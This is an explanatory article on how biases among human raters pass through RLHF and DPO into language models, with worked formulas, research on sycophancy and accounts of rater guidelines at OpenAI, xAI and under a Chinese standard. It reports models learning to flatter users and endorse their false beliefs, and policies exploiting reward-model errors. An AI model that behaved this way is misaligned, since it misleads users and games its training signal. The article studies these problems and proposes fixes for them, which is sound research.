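# Bias and manipulation in the human feedback that trains AI models

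## How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits chatbots because good behaviour is hard to define in a formula but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credited a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard procedure. They listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems that used it.

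A model that learns from people's judgements can pick up their leanings. The developer asks for some of these leanings in its instructions to the people who judge. Others come from the judges themselves, and both they and the developer may fail to notice them. Companies have various names for the people who do this work, including reviewer, annotator, labeller and tutor, and "rater" here means any of them.

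RLHF comes late in training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. These answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

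### One preference pair, from prompt to policy

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL's answer is just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the date of its last update, with advice to check a recent source because political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair, and a large collection of these pairs is a preference dataset.

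In a commercial project, the rater also has written rules, which the developer and the company supplying the raters agree on before work starts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The rater reads two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used a scale with eight steps, which ruled out ties, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it.

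The stored pair doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so GPT-4's answer is right and the other is wrong, but GPT-4's answer is also longer and more cautious. The rater may have cared about any of these differences. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong, and that the model can still learn from which one the rater found less bad.

The next step turns wins and losses into a score. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes its final layer, and fits in its place an output that produces a single number. This is the reward model. To connect its numbers to raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

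$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the answer that lost. $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt $x$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

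Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1.1 higher than the other's has a 75% chance of winning, and a gap of 2.2 raises that to 90%. The formula can also convert a share of raters into a difference in reward. If three in four raters choose one answer over another, its reward should be about 1.1 higher. Rewards have no absolute scale, because the predictions depend only on the differences between them. Adding five to every reward would leave every prediction the same.

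The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference dataset. Suppose the untrained reward model scores Ramaphosa's answer 0.2 higher than Zuma's. The rater's choice then has a predicted probability of 55%, and the adjustment widens the gap. Because the reward model scores answers using features that many of them share, this one choice also slightly shifts its scores for other factual questions, other long answers and other answers that end by recommending a check. If longer answers won more often across the dataset, length can come to raise an answer's score whether or not any rater cared about it.

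Only then does the language model itself change. At this stage researchers call it the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

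The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average is over prompts $x$ drawn from $\rho$, the mix of prompts in training, and the inner one is over answers $y$ drawn from the policy. The dot in $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for all possible answers to $x$. The first term is therefore the average reward for the policy's answers. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to measure how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's answers, and it equals zero when the two policies agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

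The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without a penalty tends to exploit its mistakes. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far towards whatever scores well, which is one reason a slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the model.

The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of the high-scoring answers in small steps. No rater reads these answers, but the choice about South Africa now slightly influences how the policy answers a question about the president of Ghana, and whether it tells the user to check.

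Developers usually repeat this process several times because raters' choices improve a model most when the answers come from a recent version of it. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks and the developer expects to discard much of the early batches.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result depends only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to the two answers. The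 developer can then train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, making each winner more likely relative to its loser. Any bias in the pairs still carries over to the policy, as it does with a separate reward model.

### Who the raters are

Most raters work through intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit them and sell their ratings to model developers. Early workforces were small enough for developers to describe. According to Casper and colleagues, roughly half of OpenAI's raters for its 2022 work were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34. Anthropic reported a workforce that was 68% white, drawn from an initial pool that was 82% white.

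Professionals have since taken many of the better-paid jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys, and described platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. Many people who take such work have few better options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working a side job alongside a full-time one, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market.

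The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) followed a worker who trains AI models in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Katya, a pseudonym, had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT. Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, hired her after an AI interviewed her, and required her to install monitoring software. On her first project she wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. The managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or why. The project ended within days. On the next, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, judging among other things whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

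Raters' working conditions affect the quality of their judgements. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, describes complaints including low wages, unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. A rater who is rushed and unsure what the metric rewards probably relies more on qualities that are quick to see, such as length or a confident tone. Casper and colleagues add that paying per example gives raters a reason to take shortcuts, and that knowledge workers increasingly use chatbots to do such tasks.

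Ordinary users also supply judgements, unpaid, when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers in an app. Depending on the product, the company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare models.

### How much still depends on people

Developers now have two substitutes for a human rater. One is another language model that compares the answers, as in Constitutional AI, where the judging model works from a written list of principles. The other is an automatic check. A program can test whether code runs, whether a sum is correct or, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. Developers can then build preference pairs from the results.

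Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though one major provider uses Constitutional AI and there is little transparency about these practices. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he also knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data-labelling firms, though this covers much more than ratings.

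Financial analyses and advertisements can't be tested automatically the way code can, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for doing such work well, 凤凰网 reports. This moves human judgement to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. A criterion that a lawyer writes once may be used to score thousands of answers that no lawyer reads, so a bias in it could have a wider effect than a bias in any single comparison. Much the same is true of AI raters, since somebody chose the principles they apply.

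### Two kinds of bias and four ways in

Explicit bias is a preference written into the rules that raters follow. Suppose the rules require raters to prefer answers that suggest seeing a doctor when a user asks about a persistent headache. Raters comply, and the model becomes quick to recommend doctors. Implicit bias is a preference that isn't in the rules and that raters may not notice in themselves. For example, if raters keep choosing the longer of two good pancake recipes, with its neat headings, the model becomes wordy. Neither kind of bias is necessarily bad, and many people would want the rule about doctors.

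According to Lambert, several common implicit biases fall outside the criteria that a developer would think to give raters. They include a preference for agreement and flattery, and a habit of judging an answer by its opening words. Some biases are only partly implicit. In its 2022 work, OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers' judgements. If the researchers shared an unstated preference, the raters would tend to share it too. That preference would not appear in the rules, even though the company's hiring had introduced it.

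Bias can enter the process through the rules, before any rater starts work. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the outcome. Bias can also come from raters' opinions or habits, or from malice, as when someone rewards harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

The assignment of tasks is easier to overlook. If every question about taxation goes to people who think alike about it, the dataset contains no dissent on the subject, even if the workforce as a whole is varied. Lambert raises a related question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may favour an answer that agrees with them. Finally, during training, the developer decides which batches to discard, which model to start from and how large to make $\beta$.

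Researchers disagree about where the bias in a finished model mainly comes from. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became systematically more politically biased after RLHF, but say the exact cause remains unclear. The shift could come from the developer's rules, the raters' unstated preferences, a small group of determined raters, or the model and the training method, with little influence from the raters.

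A single pair of answers, like the one about South Africa's president, is not enough to tell whether the rater was rewarding accuracy, length or caution. With many thousands of pairs, someone might be able to detect a bias and trace it to its source, if they could compare cases in which the longer answer was wrong and knew which rater had judged each pair and under what rules. The developers and their vendors hold most of those records.

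## How a slight lean in judgements becomes a strong one in behaviour

If 60% of raters prefer a slanted answer, the trained model might give that answer 14% of the time or nearly always, depending on how often it gave the answer before training and on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula and the training objective are enough to calculate the rate.

Suppose a user asks a model for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can give only two answers. The slanted answer praises the plan, and the plain answer points out the flaw.

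### From a share of raters to a share of answers

Call the share of raters who prefer the slanted answer $p$, and let $g$ be the reward gap, meaning the slanted answer's reward minus the plain one's. The Bradley-Terry formula sets $p = \sigma(g)$, so

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 60% gives a gap of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

Now let $q_0$ be the probability that the starting model gives the slanted answer, and $q$ the probability after training. With only two answers, the quantity that training maximises is, up to a constant,

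$$q\,g \;-\; \beta\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

Each extra percentage point of $q$ adds the same amount of reward. The penalty, in square brackets, gets steeper as $q$ moves away from $q_0$. Training settles where one more small step would cost as much as it gains, which is where the derivative with respect to $q$ equals zero:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{g}{\beta}$$

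Taking exponentials turns this into a statement about odds (the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite):

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{g/\beta} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the model's starting odds by the result. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove the logarithmic version of this relationship for any two answers among many. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the power version in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

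Suppose the starting model praises the plan 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and 60% of raters prefer praise (odds of 1.5 to 1). With β at 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, so the trained model praises the plan about 86% of the time. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and the model praises the plan about 46% of the time. The table gives the share of slanted answers after training for other cases, all starting from 10%.

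| Raters who prefer the slanted answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 86% |
| 55% | 12% | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 14% | 46% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 31% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 60% of raters in favour, praise becomes the more common answer once β drops below about 0.18. According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice, so the two right-hand columns matter most. When β is 0.01, a 51% majority is enough to make the model praise the plan 86% of the time.

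The lean can come from a minority of raters. Suppose 10% of raters always choose praise while the other 90% are indifferent and pick at random. Praise then wins 55% of comparisons (10% plus half of 90%). With β at 0.1, the trained model praises the plan about 45% of the time, up from 10% before training.

Amplification can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that when raters disagree because of random error, giving extra weight to the majority removes the noise, as a vote would. If 60% of tired raters pick the correct answer to a sum, the model should give that answer more than 60% of the time. But the formula depends only on the size of the majority, so it amplifies a mistaken majority just as much.

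Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the sharpening. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The second account seems to fit the arithmetic better. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that without any penalty, a 51–49 split among raters leads the model to give only the majority's answer. The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour, which may have little to do with how raters split. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained shares match the raters' shares when β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, a condition that real starting models don't meet.

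### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes a reward model that reproduces the raters' shares exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of pairs, so they can miss or exaggerate a lean of a few percentage points. They can also add biases of their own. The calculation also assumes that training runs until the policy reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Stopping earlier reduces the amplification, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't remove it, because training is still moving the policy toward the same skewed target.

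The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two developers who both report a β of 0.1 may amplify their raters' leanings by very different amounts. The multipliers also compound if a developer trains in rounds and uses each round's policy as the reference for the next. Two rounds at 0.2 with the same lean have the same effect as one round at 0.1.

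Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model, follows a different formula. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this combines preferences in a fundamentally different way from standard RLHF. When a group contains only two distinct rewards, dividing by the spread makes a gap of 0.04 count as much as a gap of 0.4. The direction of a lean could therefore matter more than its size under GRPO.

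Raters' preference for typical text is a measured lean that fits the standard formula fairly directly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, keeping only pairs with equal correctness. The answer to which a base language model assigned a higher probability still tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

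In training, a lean of this kind raises the starting model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, if the starting model told one joke twice as often as an equally good one, the trained model would tell it about 100 times as often as the other. That estimate is probably far too high, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured typicality per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The direction of the effect is the same with either measure.

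### The case of sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied this reasoning to prompts in which the user signals a false belief. An example is a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. A real model has countless possible answers to this, so the paper sorts them into those that endorse the belief ($A = 1$) and those that don't ($A = 0$), and asks when training makes the endorsing group more common. Its central result, with β as defined above (the paper uses the same letter for the inverse), is

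$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the share of agreeing answers. Training gives each answer the weight $e^{r/\beta}$. The covariance on the right is positive, and agreement therefore increases, exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher weight on average than its other answers.

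When $A$ can only be 0 or 1, the right-hand side is $q_0(1-q_0)(m_1 - m_0)$ divided by the average weight of all answers. Here $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. In the business-plan example, $m_1$ is 57.7 and $m_0$ is 1, which gives a rise of 76 percentage points, from 10% to 86% as before.

The factor $q_0(1-q_0)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. This protection seems weaker than their conclusion suggests when β is small. In the business-plan example with β at 0.1, a starting share of 1% still rises to about 37%, and the final share stays down at about 5% only if the starting share is nearer 0.1%.

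For a large β, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so the covariance condition reduces to a comparison of averages. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap and trace it to raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs.

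Agreement can win most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is fawning and wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.02, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. A very strong penalty would make agreement slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, agreement would instead rise from 10% to about 85%, because training drops the fawning answers and favours the rest. The average log-odds are a reliable guide only when training pressure is weak. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, caused by a few very highly rewarded corrections.

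Real raters' preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper includes a made-up case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. The reward is guaranteed to lean the same way as the raters only if the average exceeds a margin that grows with the fitting error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average, the margin is about 0.22. A uniform 60% lean gives an average of 0.41, which exceeds the margin, but a 55% lean gives only 0.20.

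### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

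On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The figure was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so optimising for it should make a model more truthful there. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating model safety, also notes that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparisons, and that the paper doesn't establish an increase everywhere.

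Some of the apparent preference for agreement in these percentages could be a preference for an encouraging tone. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in style as well as substance, and the experimenters didn't control for length or for how warm the answers sounded.

The next experiment tested whether the measured tilt predicts behaviour. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but a larger N selects more strongly for high reward, much as a smaller β does. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the predicted direction, though the same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the answers, so some connection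 was to be expected.

In best-of-N sampling, the size of a lean can also matter very little. If a model praises the flawed plan 10% of the time and the reward model always scores praise even slightly higher, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be praise about 81% of the time, whether 51% or 90% of raters preferred praise.

The evidence is thinner for trained models. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, but comparing one pair of models can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from everything else that changed in training. Studies also disagree about whether pretrained models are already sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an early study that found sycophancy in pretrained models and a later check on OpenAI's base models that failed to reproduce the finding. Hong and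 colleagues compared 17 models and found that alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while larger scale and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to it.

### When a lean doesn't grow

If raters split evenly between the two answers, the reward gap is zero and the model keeps its starting share. In the example where 10% of raters are determined, another 10% who always chose the plain answer would cancel them out. But raters who are balanced on one question can still lean the same way on another. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters may cancel out on politics while all of them favour answers that agree with the user, perhaps because agreement feels supportive. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that covers both sides of an issue.

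A strong KL penalty also keeps a lean small. With β at 1, the 60% preference for praise raises the model's rate of praise only from 10% to 14%. But the same penalty also limits everything else the model could learn from raters, including accuracy.

A lean can also fail to grow because the behaviour it favours is uncorrelated with reward. For example, raters may like praise but dislike vagueness just as much. If the starting model's praise is usually vague, its praising answers will score no higher than its critical ones. This may change once a newer version of the model learns to praise in specific terms, because the dislike of vagueness will no longer offset the liking for praise.

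### Changing the training objective

One response is to train the model so that its answers split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, and kept a safeguard against gibberish. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can set the variety of answers separately from how closely the model stays to the starting model. They found that an intermediate setting worked best, because answers got worse as the model approached exact proportionality.

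Matching the raters makes sense where several answers are legitimate, but it makes less sense for the flawed business plan. A model that matched its raters would praise the plan 60% of the time, which is better than 86% but much worse than the 10% it started with.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction aimed at agreement alone. Whenever the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

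$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the business-plan example, λ is 0.41, equal to the reward gap, and the trained model still praises the plan 10% of the time. The paper proves that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the trained model is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. Its relative preferences among the agreeing answers, and among the correcting ones, are the same as they would be after ordinary training.

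The correction only stops sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains. It also needs a detector of agreement, applied only where the user is wrong. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the practical version uses one value for all prompts. This guarantees that sycophancy does not increase on average, but it can still increase on particular prompts.

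Related penalties have had some success. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy in best-of-N selection. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) adds a term to its training reward that penalises hedged, uniformly agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their own penalty, and they leave open how much of RLHF's other benefits it would preserve in practice compared with cruder penalties.

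## The view that the developer's written rules decide

Raters work from a manual, and those who ignore it can lose the work. One view is that bias therefore comes almost entirely from the manual, since raters mostly carry out its instructions, and that a model's values are those of whoever wrote the manual.

This argument holds that raters' own opinions partly cancel out where they differ. But everyone on a project works from the same rules, so any bias in the rules affects every rater's judgements.

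This effect could be strong. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answers about headaches that don't mention doctors, and the developer tells raters to prefer answers that do. If 90% of raters obey and the rest follow their own taste, the answer with the doctor wins 94% of comparisons (90% plus four-tenths of the remaining 10%). Its reward gap goes from −0.41 to +2.75. It would win most comparisons as long as more than one rater in six obeyed. If 80% of raters disliked mentions of doctors, about 38% would have to obey. How many do so probably depends on the rule, because advice to see a doctor offends almost nobody, while a rule about abortion might offend some raters.

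Developers can also keep using written rules without human raters. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, describes manuals of preferred ethical stances that either human reviewers or AI systems use to grade a chatbot's answers. In the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI said it intended the text as guidelines for researchers and raters producing RLHF data. Parts of the draft came from the company's earlier RLHF documentation. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly, which would leave no rater between the developer's rules and the model.

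Outsiders rarely see the manuals themselves. Three cases are unusually well documented, and in each the author of the rules had a different aim.

### OpenAI's rule of neutrality

In February 2023, after users had shared ChatGPT answers that they considered politically biased, OpenAI released part of its instructions to raters, whom it calls reviewers, under the title *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. The accompanying blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), gives the central rule that reviewers "should not favor any political group". OpenAI wrote that any bias that emerged despite this rule was a bug, not a feature.

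OpenAI's guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to much more general advice, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, reported the guidelines for reviewers on "culture war" subjects, including abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. On a touchy subject like racism, ChatGPT should offer other people's viewpoints and not judge a group as good or bad. It could give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels. It should not argue in its own voice for genocide or terrorist attacks, but it could describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made for them.

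Most people would probably accept both of those decisions, but a rule against taking sides requires someone to decide which questions it covers, and in this case OpenAI decided. A reviewer following the guidelines would approve a competent case for fossil fuels and reject an equally competent case for genocide. If OpenAI had put fossil fuels in the same category as genocide, the model would have learned to refuse to argue for fossil fuels too, whatever its reviewers thought about energy.

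OpenAI's plans for fixing bias fit the same view, because they relied largely on better rules. It promised clearer instructions about the pitfalls of bias and about controversial figures and themes. But it also said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, because their backgrounds were "an additional source of potential bias". That information would be of little use if the guidelines settled every judgement, so OpenAI apparently believed that the reviewers mattered as well as the rules.

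### xAI's model answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its raters tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described internal documents used in training the company's chatbot, Grok, and drew on conversations with seven current and former employees. Five workers said that new tutors had to review a training document setting out the company's principles. Current employees said it was still in use early that year. xAI did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

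The document lists ten points for tutors to prioritise when rating answers. One is "be unbiased". The list also includes scepticism about popular narratives and answers that don't preach or pass judgement. Someone who saw only these points might struggle to guess which company wrote them, since OpenAI also wanted its reviewers to be unbiased and its chatbot not to judge.

The differences are easier to see in xAI's more specific instructions. The company told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and described wokeness as "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was to avoid certain subjects unless a user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, which the document calls "social phobias". It was also to avoid activism centred on politics and climate. A tutor who applied these rules would mark down, for example, an answer about city planning that brought up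 racial segregation unprompted, even if everything in it was true.

Tutors also received sample answers that xAI had labelled either as "a shining example" of how Grok should behave or as a violation of the company's principles. The correct answer to whether white people can experience racism was "a hard yes", and an answer that described the effects of racism on marginalised groups was labelled a violation. An answer about the US "border crisis" was supposed to include public criticism of the government's efforts.

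Some of the examples are less partisan. If a user asked whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to acknowledge that misgendering can be hurtful but explain that the scale of harm is very different. Few people of any politics would disagree. In another example, a user asked about Disney's "diversity quota", and Grok said that it had no personal opinions but then said that such a quota could be beneficial. xAI objected partly because the answer discussed Disney's characters instead of its workforce, and partly because it contradicted itself. The second complaint would be fair for an answer with any political slant.

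The examples probably influence tutors more than the principles do. A tutor can't work out from "Be unbiased" how to grade an answer about police budgets, but can make a reasonable guess after just seeing which answers about racism and the border passed.

xAI's instructions covered the choice of prompts as well. Two people described a project on "political neutrality", begun in late 2024, in which workers wrote questions to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity and then adjusted its answers. They were to watch for terms like LGBTQ+ appearing unprompted. Choosing the prompts lets a developer decide which subjects get the most training, before anyone compares two answers. In an image project called Aurora, four of the ten example images given to tutors were explicitly political, including one of the financier George Soros in hell. Workers said they had been told that the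 images they reviewed came from users' requests on X, so the politics may partly reflect what users wanted.

Four workers felt that xAI's training methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One worker said that the training process for tutors appeared designed to filter out people with more left-leaning views. That worker is anonymous, and the article gives no test questions, pass rates or cases of rejected tutors to support this impression. Another worker, with previous experience in the industry, called the focus on political issues "very normal work".

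If the claim about filtering is right, it supports the view that the developer decides, but not quite that its written rules do. xAI would have been selecting tutors who already agreed with the document, so their ratings couldn't show whether they were following it or their own opinions. xAI would also have had less reason to select for opinion if it expected every tutor to apply the document faithfully.

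It is hard to know how unusual xAI's manual was. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies like OpenAI or Meta train chatbots on polarising subjects, but that xAI seemed to be the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance. How closely the finished models followed their makers' rules is a separate question. *SpecEval* (2025) found that gpt-4.1 averaged 79% for adherence to OpenAI's published rules. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarised tests in which xAI's updates moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left.

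### China's list of forbidden content

In China the state has written rules for raters at many companies. The Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included China's national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

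The standard requires separate rules for ratings meant to make a model more capable and ratings meant to make it safer. Before starting work, raters must complete training and pass an exam on relevant laws, the rating rules, the software, data security and recognising risky content. They must retrain and retake the exam periodically or whenever the rules change substantially. The person who rates an item may not also review it. If several raters disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision, and a supervisor spot-checks everyone.

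For safety data, the preferred answer in a pair must not contain any of the listed risks, and at least one reviewer must approve each item. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the organiser must discard the whole batch. For capability data, a sample is checked by hand, and the batch is void if the check finds illegal or harmful content.

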